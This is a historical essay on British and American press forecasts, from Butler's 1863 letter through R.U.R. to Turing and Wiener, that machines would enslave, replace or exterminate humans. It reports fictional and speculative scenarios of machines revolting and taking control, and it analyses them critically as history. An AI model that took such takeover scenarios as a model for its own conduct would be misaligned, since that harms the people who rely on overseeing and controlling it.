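# Press forecasts of human servitude or extinction by machines, from the "electronic brain" to the AI extinction debate

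## What the forecasts were, and the idea before the computer, 1863 to 1945

From the mid-1940s to the 1960s, newspapers and magazines in Britain and the United States told general readers that machines might one day rule people, take their place or destroy them. The machines were the first electronic computers, which reporters usually called electronic brains, but also mechanical brains or giant brains. In a typical item on 11 June 1949, *The Times* of London quoted Alan Turing, a mathematician working with the new computer at Manchester University, who saw no reason why such a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". Turing did not mention masters and slaves or human extinction in that item, but other people did in other papers, and headline writers often did not distinguish between these possibilities.

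Forecasts of servitude, replacement and extinction are different claims. In a servitude forecast, people survive but serve machines, depend on them or live under their rule. In a replacement forecast, machines succeed humans as the dominant kind of being, whether or not humans die out. In an extinction forecast, machines cause the death of every human being. A writer can hold one of these views and reject the others. Factory workers can be servants of a conveyor belt that has no intentions, and machines could in principle dominate the earth while people lived comfortably. The relevant evidence also differs, since proof that industrial workers have lost their skills bears on servitude but not on extinction.

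### The first computers and the word "brain"

The best known of the early machines was ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army and showed to the press in February 1946. It had about 18,000 vacuum tubes and performed some 5,000 additions a second. It could calculate the path of an artillery shell in about half a minute, which took a person with a desk calculator many hours. But operators had to reset switches and replug cables by hand for each new problem, which sometimes took days. In June 1948 an experimental machine at Manchester ran a program from its own electronic memory, and after that operators could change a computer's task by changing its stored instructions. These computers could follow long chains of arithmetic and choose between two courses according to a result, but they could not see, move about, understand a sentence or set themselves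 a goal.

The name "brain" stuck partly because calculation had been human work. Before the 1940s a "computer" was usually a person who did sums for a living. Engineers also encouraged the comparison. In his 1945 design for ENIAC's successor, John von Neumann wrote of the machine's memory and organs, and likened its switching elements to nerve cells. Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, built a field on the likeness and in 1948 named it cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and acts on the gap between that reading and the setting, and Wiener saw the same kind of process in a hand reaching for a pencil.

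Automation, the use of self-regulating machinery and later computers to do work without continuous human operation, is a separate subject from thinking machines. A factory can have a good deal of automation without any machine that a reporter would call an "electronic brain". Newspapers printed worries about both thinking machines and machines in the workplace well before the electronic computer existed.

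### Samuel Butler's letter of 1863

Samuel Butler, a young Englishman in New Zealand who later became known as a novelist, published one of the earliest such forecasts on 13 June 1863. *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared as a letter to the editor, signed "Cellarius", in The Press, a colonial newspaper in Christchurch that was barely two years old. Butler had arrived in New Zealand at about the time Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in the autumn of 1859, and received a copy in 1860 or 1861, according to the chronology in Jones (1912).

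Butler traced all machinery back to the lever. He wrote that machines had advanced from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, faster than plants and animals had ever developed. He therefore proposed to treat machines as a new kingdom of life, after the mineral, vegetable and animal kingdoms. Borrowing from Darwin, he argued that "subservience to the use of man" does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, because people keep and improve the designs that serve them and the rest die out. This process doesn't require machines to have a will of their own. Butler also expected machines to shrink as they advanced, as the watch had shrunk from the cumbrous clocks of the thirteenth century, and he imagined clocks dying out like the great extinct reptiles.

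He then asked what creature would follow man "in the supremacy of the earth", and answered that people were making their own successors. Every day they gave machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves and act on their own, and this ability would do for machines what intellect had done for people. Over a very long time humans would find themselves the inferior race, and would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. By then they would already be feeding the machines fuel, repairing them and making new ones out of the dead ones.

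Butler supposed that people would probably be better off as the machines' domestic animals than in their present wild state. Humans, he reasoned, treat their horses and cattle kindly, on the whole, because they need them. Machines would need humans even more, above all to reproduce, since only people could build the next generation, so the interests of the two races were inseparable. The case for kind treatment rests on this need, and Butler saw that it might end. He allowed that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, that people had an interest in bringing this about, and that machinery was already making machinery, but he judged the day very remote. In the terms set out above, he forecast both replacement and servitude, and ruled out extinction only for as long as machines could not make more machines without people.

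In the last part of the letter, Butler wrote that more men were becoming slaves to the machines every day and that machine supremacy was only a question of time. He called for an immediate "war to the death" in which well-wishers of the species would destroy every machine and return to the primeval condition of the race. If this was impossible because people could no longer do without machines, he argued, then their servitude had already begun and they had acquiesced in it. The argument is a little too easy, because by the same reasoning people are slaves to bread, and depending on a thing does not give it any power to command.

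It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant any of this, because he wrote the entire piece, including the call to arms, in a mock-learned manner. He described the machines as morally perfect, free of envy and bad conscience, in phrases taken from Hamlet's soliloquy. He regretted that the courtship and marriage of steam engines seemed so far off, and he observed that meat-eating had added greatly to the happiness of the animals eaten. At the end he offered his theory free of charge to the members of the Philosophical Society.

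Butler returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon*, which appeared anonymously in 1872. In a preface dated 7 August 1901, which a newspaper correspondent cites in *Butler and Mesopotamia*, on the Papers Past archive, he recalled that the letter was the first part of the novel that he wrote. The narrator of *Erewhon* reaches a hidden country whose people carried out the war that Cellarius demanded, destroying most of their mechanical inventions in a revolution long ago. He translates the treatise that explains why they did so, "The Book of the Machines", which fills three chapters.

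Some reviewers took these chapters for a joke at Darwin's expense. Butler denied it in his *Preface to Second Edition*, which Standard Ebooks reprints. He professed the deepest admiration for Darwin and said he had wanted to give an example of the "specious misuse of analogy", aimed at another book that he declined to name. Anyone who cites Butler as a prophet of machine rule has to account for his public statement that the reasoning was specious. That statement does not settle whether the reasoning is bad, and the steps about selection and dependence can be judged apart from the jokes.

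A printed copy of Butler's letter, *Darwin among the machines*, is among Darwin's own papers at Cambridge University Library, and both Turing and Wiener later referred to Butler when they wrote about machines getting out of control. The Press reprinted the letter on 5 December 1935 as the most notable of Butler's contributions to the paper. The digitised text of that reprint lacks the passage about the inferior race and goes straight from the question of man's successor to the horse and the dog.

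### R.U.R. and the word "robot"

People survive in Butler's forecast. The story of artificial workers killing almost everyone reached a wide public through *R.U.R.*, a play that the Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote in 1920. It opened in Prague early in 1921 and in New York in October 1922, where it ran for 184 performances.

The play also introduced the word "robot", which Čapek credited to his brother Josef, a painter. In a Czech newspaper on 24 December 1933, Čapek wrote that he had thought of calling his artificial workers *Laboři* but found the name too literal, and that Josef suggested *Roboti*. The literary journal Blackbird published a translation of this account in *Inventing Roboti* (2022). The Czech word *robota* means drudgery or servitude, according to Seton Hill University's page on *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

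In the English version of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the robots are made of a chemical substitute for living matter rather than metal. A physiologist named Rossum discovers the substance, and his successor, an engineer, uses it to manufacture a simplified worker. The engineer leaves out everything that does not contribute to work, such as the wish to play the piano or go for a walk, because the best worker "from a practical point of view" is the cheapest. Customers buy robots by the thousand, first as labourers and later as soldiers.

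The revolt starts because Helena, the wife of the factory's general manager, pities the robots. At her request, the scientist Dr. Gall secretly alters the formula for a few hundred of them, and these become the ringleaders. By this time robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, and they quickly seize the firearms, railways, ships and radio stations. In a printed manifesto they call man a parasite and order robots everywhere to "kill all mankind" but to save the factories and raw materials, since "Work must not be stopped." The only man they spare on the island is the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands, and a year later he is the last human being on earth.

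Čapek complicates Butler's point about dependence here, whether or not he had Butler in mind. The best robots last about twenty years, and they cannot make more robots without Rossum's manuscript. The factory's managers expect the robots to submit once they discover this. But Helena has burned the manuscript, and the robots kill the people who might have reconstructed it before they realize what they have lost. Mutual dependence protects people only if the other side understands it in time. The managers also plan a second safeguard, "National Robots" with different languages whom they would incite to hate one another, but the revolt comes before they can build the factories.

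The play also shows how humanity could die out without being killed. Human births have been falling all over the world while robots do the work, and the Seton Hill University page links this decline to an industrial order that has made people superfluous. The ending is closer to replacement than to simple extinction, because two of the humanised robots, a young man and a young woman, fall in love, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

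Čapek was writing a play rather than a forecast, and he objected when critics read it mainly as a work about robots. After George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of the play in London, he replied in the *Saturday Review* that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". Much of the dialogue supports him. While the robots surround the house, Alquist blames the shareholders' dividends for the ruin of mankind, and the general manager insists that he only wanted to free people from degrading labour. But the word "robot" and the idea of a robot uprising were what passed into general use. People soon associated the word with clanking metal machines, though there were none in Čapek's play.

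### Factory hands and metal men in the interwar press

American newspapers ran many robot stories in the late 1920s and the 1930s. Several are easiest to find today as transcriptions or extracts on the technology site Gizmodo. As reproduced there, some are only about factory work.

On 10 November 1929 the *Helena Daily Independent* of Montana printed a short dispatch from Birmingham, England, reproduced in Gizmodo's *World of Robots (1929)*. According to the dispatch, the Institute of Industrial Welfare expected the world of 1950 to be "a place of mechanical men". Skill would have vanished from industry, and men would be "slaves of machines", working ceaselessly for mass production. The institute was trying to develop "leisure skill" to make up for the loss. The item names no spokesman and has no direct quotation, so the phrase about slaves may be the institute's own or the reporter's. The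 dispatch forecasts servitude to the assembly line and mentions no machines that think or give orders. Gizmodo overstates it by introducing it as a piece about robots that would enslave humanity by 1950. The "mechanical men" could even be the workers themselves, reduced to repeating one motion.

The same subject filled a symposium that *Popular Mechanics*, a magazine for hobbyists and tinkerers, published in 1932 under the title "Machines—Masters or Slaves?". A post by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books describes and quotes it. Five contributors weighed in, and their evidence was about dependence and jobs:

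- Raymond Fosdick of the Rockefeller Foundation held that machines had become the sole support of hundreds of millions of people, and that half the world would perish within a month if they stopped.
- W. E. Wickenden of the Case School of Applied Science calculated that it would take at least five billion human slaves to do the machines' work by muscle. That is more than twice the number of people then alive.
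- William Green, president of the American Federation of Labor, counted the jobs lost. One man could now turn out 32,000 razor blades in the time that 500 had taken in 1913, and one machinist with a gang of semi-automatic machines replaced twenty-six skilled mechanics.

Fosdick's claim is Butler's trap without the satire, because people who would starve if the machines stopped cannot safely destroy them. The magazine was nevertheless optimistic. It described the machine as a servant that freed people from drudgery and gave them more leisure, and it expected common sense to end the machine's use for exploitation. This is a weak answer to Green, because a mechanic who has lost his job to a machine did not choose his leisure. Neither the worry nor the reassurance depended on machines having minds.

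The most famous robot story of the decade did involve a metal man. In the autumn of 1932 American papers reported that Alpha, a robot the inventor Harry May was exhibiting in England, had shot its maker. Gizmodo's *Our Dread of Robots (1932)* reproduces in full a fairly restrained version, the editorial "Our Dread of Robots" from the *Ruston Daily Leader* of Louisiana, dated 27 September 1932. The editorial described a big steel figure, operated by wireless, that could fire a revolver at a target on command, and said that one day it fired before the command and hit the inventor in the hand. The inventor supposedly remarked that he had always had a feeling the robot would turn on him.

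Other accounts were more dramatic. In the version that Gizmodo's *Alpha the Robot Shoots His Inventor (1932)* follows, the two-ton robot stood up before an audience in Brighton, ignored an order to sit, stepped forward and slowly raised the pistol while women screamed. An article in Slate (2011) found that papers across the United States mostly reported the story as fact. The *Salt Lake Tribune* ran its own version that October, beginning "It was going to be a very scientific evening". Gizmodo's *The "true story" of a robot who shot his creator in 1932* interprets that version as a mixture of fiction and reality.

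Later evidence casts doubt on the 1932 reports that Alpha got up and advanced on someone. When May brought the robot to Macy's department store in New York in 1934, Time's *Science* column described an ingenious automaton 6 feet 4 inches tall, with a revolver in its fist and its feet "securely bolted to the floor". Gizmodo's *Coming to America* says that a film from the same year shows Alpha firing blanks, and calls the American reports of 1932 wildly exaggerated. A robot that had to be bolted to the floor in 1934 is unlikely to have walked two years earlier. If anything happened in 1932, a gun probably went off too soon.

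The Ruston editorial compared the accident with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and called the runaway mechanical man the modern ghost story. Its writer thought people were chilled by a steel monster with "no brain or heart to control it", a body without a soul. Electronic brains would arouse nearly the opposite fear, since they had no limbs and people worried about how well they might come to think. In closing, the writer suspected that a psychologist could trace the dread of mechanical monsters to the way machinery had changed the lives of the wage-earner, the farmer, the printer and everyone else. A later article at Gizmodo Australia makes a similar connection, citing a book by Virginia Postrel for the figure that, by the end of the Great Depression, about a quarter of jobless Americans blamed automation for their unemployment. That figure makes the guess plausible, but it does not show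 that the people who blamed machines were the same people who believed in Alpha.

Only one of these press items depended on machines that could think. The *San Antonio Light* of 17 October 1937 ran an illustrated article on a future world of metal men, and Gizmodo's *A Whole World of Metal Men? (1937)* reproduces an extract. The newspaper attributed the forecast to a Professor von Schmidt, but the extract doesn't give his first name or university. He thought it possible that robots would learn to control one another, outlive their creators and "perhaps wipe out" mankind. Alternatively, they might become supermen who despised their inferior inventors and shut them up in reservations and escape-proof prisons until the human race died out. Both outcomes end with humans extinct and robots in possession of the earth, though in the second, extinction comes more slowly, through captivity.

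In the reporter's account, von Schmidt hedged, saying that robots "may" become such supermen and would "perhaps" destroy their makers. The reporter went further, telling readers that thoughtful men in Europe believed all this was becoming likely, with inventions that science had already perfected. No machine of 1937 could form a plan or run a prison. The extract does not include the names of the men or the inventions, or any explanation of how a machine would come to despise anybody. Čapek had at least included a scientist who changed the robots' formula.

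## British "electronic brain" stories, 1946 to 1951

An after-dinner speech by Admiral Lord Mountbatten did much to start the British stories about electronic brains. Mountbatten, who had commanded the Allied forces in South East Asia during the war, was a radio specialist and president of the British Institution of Radio Engineers. He addressed its members in London at the end of October 1946, and newspapers around the world reported the speech.

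### Mountbatten's "revolution of the mind"

The Daily Mail's *Electric brain thinks for man* (1946) reported the speech at length the next day, and the phone company Orange later reproduced the article on a promotional web page. It quoted Mountbatten describing the electronic brain as a device for controlling other machinery. The device would take in information about the state of that machinery and link it to whatever action would keep the machinery in line with "the overall directions given to it by man". Radio valves (vacuum tubes) would activate each other as brain cells do. His example was ENIAC, which he said used as much power as 100 electric radiators. It took four seconds to solve a problem about the flight of projectiles that took a mathematician about ten days, a more dramatic comparison than the usual one.

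He then said that machines already in use could "exercise a degree of memory", and that engineers were designing others to exercise "those hitherto human prerogatives of choice and judgment". One of these could play "a rather mediocre game of chess". He concluded that the world faced a "revolution of the mind", and that scientists had been too inclined to sit in their ivory towers and take no responsibility for the results of their inventions.

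Mountbatten's electronic brain works to human orders, and his warning was about the conduct of scientists, so none of this is a forecast of servitude, replacement or extinction. "Choice and judgment" meant only the ability to take one of two courses depending on a result. Max Newman, the mathematician who had started the Manchester computer project, later explained this on the radio by comparing the machine to a train. The machine obeys an instruction, he said, in the same sense that a train obeys the points, going to Crewe if they are set one way and to Macclesfield if they are set the other. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) quotes the passage from the BBC's transcript. Newspaper readers in 1946 had no such explanation and would naturally have taken "judgment" to mean what it means in a person.

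The Daily Mail's headline went further than Mountbatten did. He never used the word "think" in the passages the reporter quoted. The reporter's opening sentence also described a brain that man "now had at his disposal", but it was mostly still at the design stage.

The story also changed as it travelled. The Christchurch Press, which had printed Samuel Butler's letter, ran a short agency report on 4 November 1946 under the heading *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946). Its London correspondent wrote that one of the new machines could play a game of chess, but left out "rather mediocre", the only phrase by which a reader could have judged how good the machine was likely to be. The correspondent also credited Mountbatten with predicting a desk-sized memory machine that would replace the reference library, an idea the Daily Mail attributed to Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research in the United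 States. The Press did include a sharper attack on scientists, missing from the Daily Mail, in which Mountbatten called their "Pontius Pilate attitude" anti-social.

### Hartree's protest

Douglas Hartree, a physicist who had used ENIAC on a visit to the United States and had just become a professor at Cambridge, objected to the name "electronic brain" almost at once. *The Times* printed his protest on 7 November 1946. He explained his reasons in a book three years later, and Gonçalves's *Can machines think?* quotes the passage at length. Hartree wrote that even "the more responsible press" had begun to use the term for calculating machines and for automatic pilots in aircraft. The layman would conclude that such equipment could think for itself, "whereas this is just what it cannot do". Hartree explained that the designer and the operator have to do all the thinking beforehand, and the machine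 follows their instructions exactly. He added that this was true even when the instructions involved "judgment", the word Mountbatten had used.

Hartree had since discovered that Ada Lovelace had made the same point a century earlier. In her notes on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, she wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. If she was right, a machine could not decide to rebel, and the fear of machine rule had no basis. But Hartree allowed that someone might one day build equipment that could learn and think for itself, and he called the question stimulating and exciting. He denied only that the machines then built or planned could do this.

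On the same day as the protest, the *Daily Telegraph* published an article based on interviews with Hartree and Turing about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), which Turing had designed for the National Physical Laboratory near London. The *Telegraph* promised in its headline that the machine would "speed jet flying". Hartree said its implications were too vast for anyone to conceive how they would affect civilisation, but insisted it would always require a great deal of thought from its operator and could never completely replace the human brain. He added that the fashion for decrying human reason was "a path which leads straight to Nazism". Turing thought that in perhaps thirty years people might put a question to the machine as easily as to another person.

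By his remark about Nazism, Hartree presumably meant that people who think little of reason will give it up to anyone who claims authority, which was a serious concern in 1946. He was worried about what people might come to believe rather than what a machine might do. In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves traces Hartree's disagreement with Turing to their different ideas of what computers were for. Hartree valued their speed and had in mind physics, logistics, energy and warfare, while Turing was interested in biology and cognition and expected machines to outperform people intellectually.

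The newspapers carried on despite the protest. Two days later the *Surrey Comet*, the laboratory's local paper, described the feats to come from "Britain's new electronic brain". The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *Alan Turing's Electronic Brain* includes an extract. In January 1947 a reporter for the London *Evening News* named the four leading scientists working on the £125,000 "electronic brain", including Hartree.

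That report, which the Bay of Plenty Times in New Zealand reprinted as *Machine with a Memory* (1947), is otherwise sober. The reporter explained that a human operator would plan the work in a long series of instructions on punched tape or cards, that the machine would calculate with only the figures 0 and 1, and that it would multiply two ten-figure numbers in a five-hundredth of a second. Apart from the nickname, Hartree could have written most of it. Journalists could use the word "brain" without believing that the machine could think, so a count of headlines containing it would exaggerate how many people were predicting anything alarming.

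### "The monster in control"

The most alarming newspaper phrases of the period are hard to trace. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, an Oxford University Press blog post from January 2018, quotes several from the late 1940s and early 1950s. In these forecasts, "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and reduce human beings to "degenerate serfs". Thinking machines would "make many people now essential redundant", and people would at best be "moronic button-pushers, lever-pullers, and dial-watchers" serving an "aristocracy of super-minds". Three of the phrases had already appeared in *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), an article in which the philosopher Diane Proudfoot dated the reaction to the mid-1940s.

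Neither the blog post nor the article gives a newspaper, a date or a speaker for any of these phrases. The phrases are therefore evidence only as later quotations, and they could have come from a scientist, a reporter or a headline writer. In *Turing and the first electronic brains*, Proudfoot and Copeland (2019) devoted a chapter to what newspapers said, which is probably the best place to start looking for the originals.

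Most of the phrases are about servitude, though some are ambiguous even about that. The "aristocracy of super-minds" could equally be a ruling class of machines or the few clever people whom the machines had not made redundant. In the second case, the button-pushers would be serving other humans, much like the "slaves of machines" in the Birmingham dispatch of 1929.

Only one phrase is about everyone dying. According to Oxford University Press, a newspaper article warned that humans might become extinct, the "victims of their own brain products". The word "extinct" is outside the quotation marks, and *Mocking AI Panic* quotes the warning as saying that humans would "perish, victims of their own brain products". "Perish" is strong enough to make this an extinction forecast if machines were to do the killing, but it is hard to be sure of that without the rest of the article. A "brain product"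 could be an electronic brain or anything else that human brains have produced, and a writer in the late 1940s might have been thinking of the atom bomb.

When the National Physical Laboratory displayed a pilot model of the ACE to the public, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb", according to Oxford University Press. The pilot model first worked in 1950, so the comparison cannot be from the mid-1940s. It expresses fear of the machine without predicting what the machine would do, so it isn't a forecast.

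On 15 July 1949 the author and former diplomat Harold Nicolson wrote an uneasy article about EDSAC, the computer that Maurice Wilkes had built at Cambridge, in *Marginal Comment*, his weekly column for *The Spectator* (Nicolson, 1949). He took his facts from an article in the *Star*, a London evening paper. That article warned readers that the machine was not a mechanical brain and could not think. Nicolson repeated the warning, then called the machine "the monster" for the rest of the column.

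Much of it is comedy. He imagined a defective valve causing an engineer to build a bridge 458,763 miles too long, or a frayed wire causing the machine to calculate that Luton's population was fifteen million times larger than London's. He reported that mathematicians cured the monster of pride by asking it to multiply a number by zero, which kept it toiling for hours. He almost certainly meant division by zero, which can trap a calculating machine in an endless loop. He also joked about a real difficulty, asking how anybody could know when the calculator had gone wrong if nobody could calculate as fast.

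The column becomes more serious when Nicolson turns to a rumour from America that machines would eventually work with words, and even write sonnets and speeches. He did not mind their doing sums. He feared a day when machines would measure human happiness and suffering, and when "our gifts of invention dominate, and then destroy, our capacity for thought". This is a forecast of servitude through dependence, in which people lose the ability to think because they have invented machines to do it for them, without the machines intending any harm. It would hold even if Hartree and Lovelace were entirely right about what machines can do.

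### Computers as oracles

Other reporters on the same machines were hopeful, and they exaggerated at least as much. *Mechanical Brain* (1947), a cable from London printed in the New Zealand daily the Wanganui Chronicle on 4 October, announced that "Doctor C. V. Wilkes" had completed a two-ton brain called Edsac. Wilkes's initials were M. V., and the machine did not operate until May 1949. The cable credited it with 100,000 calculations a minute and with solving "problems too complicated for the human mind". Oxford University Press quotes a version that refers instead to "philosophical problems", and in which Wilkes also predicts sensational discoveries in astronomy and atomic physics. Once EDSAC was running, Nicolson gave its speed as 15,000 basic operations a minute, less than a sixth of the cable's figure, although the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

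Wilkes sounded more cautious when he spoke on the BBC in June 1951. By then EDSAC had helped with research on the orbits of minor planets, the structure of gaseous stars and the behaviour of radio waves in the upper atmosphere. But Jones records that he told listeners one could count the world's working electronic computers on the fingers of one hand, and that nobody had yet programmed one to play bridge.

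In November 1949 the neurologist Grey Walter told a Rotary meeting in Bristol about a machine that would forecast the future. According to *Brain Thinks with 10,000 Cells* (1949), a short item in a New Zealand paper, the Grey River Argus, its operators would feed in figures on food production, prices, taxation, church-going and hundreds of other things, and then "keep on turning the handle". The machine would then produce accurate predictions, such as the effect in five years' time of devaluing the pound, which the government had done that September.

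The headline and opening sentence are in the present tense, as if the brain existed. Further down, the report says that British scientists had discussed building one and that Walter understood preliminary consultations to have begun. In the report, Walter gave no reason to expect that enough statistics would reveal a society's future.

He also warned that, in the hands of an unscrupulous nation, the machine's power of prophecy might lead to "self-destruction by a nation seeking world power". He feared what a government might do with the machine, although his public warning can easily be mistaken for an early forecast of machine takeover. The machine he described has no aims of its own, and the disaster depends on its being obedient and accurate.

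### Jefferson's lecture and the sonnet

In June 1949, another lecture brought the question of whether a machine could have a mind into the newspapers. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon and professor at Manchester, gave the Lister Oration, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", in London on 9 June. He argued that nobody could call a machine the equal of a brain until it wrote a sonnet or composed a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew what it had written. *The Times* reported the lecture the next day under the headline "No mind for mechanical man", on page 2 according to *Newspaper articles about AI in The Times in 1949*, a post to a scholarly mailing list.

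The headline fairly summarized Jefferson's conclusion but left out his motive. In the printed lecture he complained that the idea of people thinking like machines suited certain political dogmas "inimical to man's happiness" and eroded religious beliefs that supported social conduct. Like Hartree, he thought the danger came from a theory about human beings, not from anything a computer might do to them.

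A reporter for *The Times* then asked Turing for a reply, which the paper printed on 11 June. Turing said he expected machines to compete with the human intellect on equal terms, and called the present machine "only a foretaste of what is to come". He did not rule out even sonnets by machines, though he conceded that the comparison was a little unfair because another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet. He also said that the research at Manchester would try to find out how far the machine could think for itself. *The Turing Test, 1950*, a page by Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges in the Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, points out that this was in no way the laboratory's official purpose, and that Turing's senior colleagues would never have said it.

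People disagreed about how to take the reply. Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk at Downside Abbey, wrote to *The Times* and urged "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He thought even materialists would have to guard against the machines' possible hostility, as Butler's Erewhonians had. The *British Medical Journal*, which printed Jefferson's lecture two weeks later, remarked in an editorial that Turing probably "did not mean this to be taken too seriously". In the same issue, Newman tried to calm the debate. He suggested asking first whether machines could imitate anything that deserved to be called thought, rather than whether they could imitate every kind of thought, and he proposed to begin with mathematics.

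### Turing on machines taking control

Turing returned to the subject on 15 May 1951 with a twenty-minute talk in a series on the BBC's Third Programme, a radio service for serious music, literature and ideas. The other speakers in the series were Hartree, Newman, Wilkes and the engineer Freddie Williams. A typical Third Programme talk had about 90,000 listeners, far fewer people than read a popular newspaper. Jones found from the transcripts that the speakers repeatedly assured listeners that the work would not lead to the electronic brains of popular journalism, though Turing was something of an exception. He said that most scientists probably regarded the term "mechanical brain" as a mere newspaper stunt, but that he considered it not altogether unreasonable.

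He argued that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program it can do the work of any other calculating machine. If the brain is also a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer can behave like a brain. He said that the computers of 1951 did not yet do so and that he did not know how to write the program, though he believed writing it would be close to teaching.

The obvious reply was Lovelace's, that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. The five pioneers disagreed about this. Hartree accepted it and had just repeated it in his own talk. Newman had reservations, because a moderately long program could lead to operations too complicated for its own author to predict. Turing granted that a machine does only what people order it to do, but denied that people must know the consequences of their orders when they give them. He had been working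 on this answer since at least February 1947, when he told the London Mathematical Society that "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience". A computer holds its instructions in the same store as its numbers, so it can alter the instructions as it runs.

Turing's point considerably weakens Hartree's reassurance, because a machine can surprise its owners by following instructions whose results nobody has foreseen.

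Towards the end of the broadcast he considered the possibility that machines might come to think better than people. He expected the human species to feel "greatly humbled" even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power when it mattered. He compared this with the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us, which he said nobody worries about because both have lived beside people for so long without growing much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

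He went further in another text from about the same time, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He asked his audience to assume, for the sake of argument, that thinking machines were possible. He predicted that intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but would probably find plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he concluded, in the way Butler had described in *Erewhon*.

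Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, identifies this text by Turing as a lecture to the 51 Society, a Manchester group, although other writers have called it a BBC broadcast. The difference affects how many people could have heard his strongest forecast, which may not have reached newspaper readers at the time.

An Oxford University Press blog post interprets Turing's remarks as satire, aimed at the same alarmists who wrote about monsters and serfs. On this reading, he signalled his irony by citing a satirical novel and then compared the machines to pigs and rats. The post also points out that he called the prospect of machines superseding humans "remote", and that in 1952 he thought it would be at least 100 years before a computer passed his test for thinking.

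The recollections of Turing's friends give this some support. Gonçalves quotes Robin Gandy, his only doctoral student, who recalled Turing reading parts of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence aloud "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". But Gandy also said Turing wrote the paper as propaganda, to persuade people that computers were capable of behaviour they would have to call intelligent. Another friend, Denis Williams, found jest and earnestness "often closely intermingled" in him.

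The case for pure mockery is weaker when the quotations are read in context. Turing cited *Erewhon* in the lecture and mentioned the pigs and rats in the broadcast, so the citation cannot be a signal about how to hear the remark about animals. His full phrase in the broadcast was "remote but not astronomically remote", and he added that the danger was certainly something which could give us anxiety. He also used the animals to argue that another species could in principle overtake us, and that machines were the nearer threat because the animals, unlike machines, were not becoming more intelligent.

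Turing made similar claims when he was not teasing an audience. In a private letter to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley, written in about June 1951 and printed by Gonçalves, he said that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what machines and brains can do would fail. He wrote that a thinking machine would never be a man but "another species of the thinking genus". He also allowed that the necessary storage might be more than anyone would ever have. In an internal report of 1948 he had already listed, among the objections to intelligent machinery, people's unwillingness to admit that mankind could have intellectual rivals, and noted that intellectuals had more to lose than others.

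So the jokes seem to have had a serious point, and to have been aimed mainly at human vanity, especially that of intellectuals. Turing was not an alarmist, though. He didn't ask anyone to stop building the machines, and he was trying harder than anyone else in Britain to make them think. He forecast that machines would replace people, but didn't suggest that people would die. He gave reasons why machines might become cleverer than people, but left it to Butler to explain why cleverer machines would want control or how they would get it from people who could turn off the power.

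Jones could find only one review of the broadcast, by Martin Armstrong in *The Listener*, the BBC's weekly magazine. Armstrong disliked the idea of a thinking machine but said it did not frighten him. He thought the idea rested on a misuse of words.

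## American warnings of rule by machines, 1948 to 1950

On 22 September 1948, nearly three years before Turing's broadcast, the Brooklyn Daily Eagle ran the headline *Warns Machines May Some Day Take Over The World*. The warning came from Warren McCulloch, a professor of psychiatry at the University of Illinois who studied the brain as an electrical network.

The article survives as a clipping on a blog. The blogger summarises it as a worry that intelligent machines might eventually rule humankind. A headline writer chose the words "take over the world", and the blogger wrote the summary more than sixty years later, so neither is good evidence of McCulloch's own wording. The headline gives no date beyond "some day" and no account of how the machines would take over.

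McCulloch's other statements suggest why he might have thought rule by machines possible. Norbert Wiener thought the brain resembled a computing machine. McCulloch went further and held that the brain is a computer, with about 10 billion nerve cells acting as living relays, as Time's *The Thinking Machine* reported in 1950. If he was right, nothing in principle stops engineers from building an equal or better one. In 1952 he also described John von Neumann's proposal for a machine that would pick up parts from its surroundings, assemble another machine like itself and copy its own program into it. Such a machine could reproduce without people, which would remove the safeguard in Samuel Butler's forecast. But McCulloch may not have had this proposal in mind in 1948.

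Other headlines of these years were reassuring. The Los Angeles Times ran *Era of 'Thinking Machines' Forecast In UCLA Preview* (1948) on 30 July and *Most Amazing Machines Still Depend on Man* (1948) two days later. In September 1949 the weekly Science News published *Electronic Brains Must Be Told What to Think* (1949), a title that restates Lovelace's objection.

### The sentence that *Time* left out

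Wiener supplied most of the material for the American warnings. In his book *Cybernetics*, he wrote that automatic machinery had made the dominance of machines imagined by Butler "a most immediate and non-metaphorical problem". The passage containing this sentence now circulates separately as Wiener (1948), *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*.

The rest of the passage is about wages, although the sentence on its own looks like a forecast of machine rule. Wiener wrote that the new machines would give the human race a collection of mechanical slaves, and that anyone who has to compete with slave labour has to accept the conditions of slave labour. He pointed out that no labourer with a pick and shovel can live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm in this way, and the second would devalue the human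 brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive the change, but once it was complete, the average person would have nothing to sell "that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

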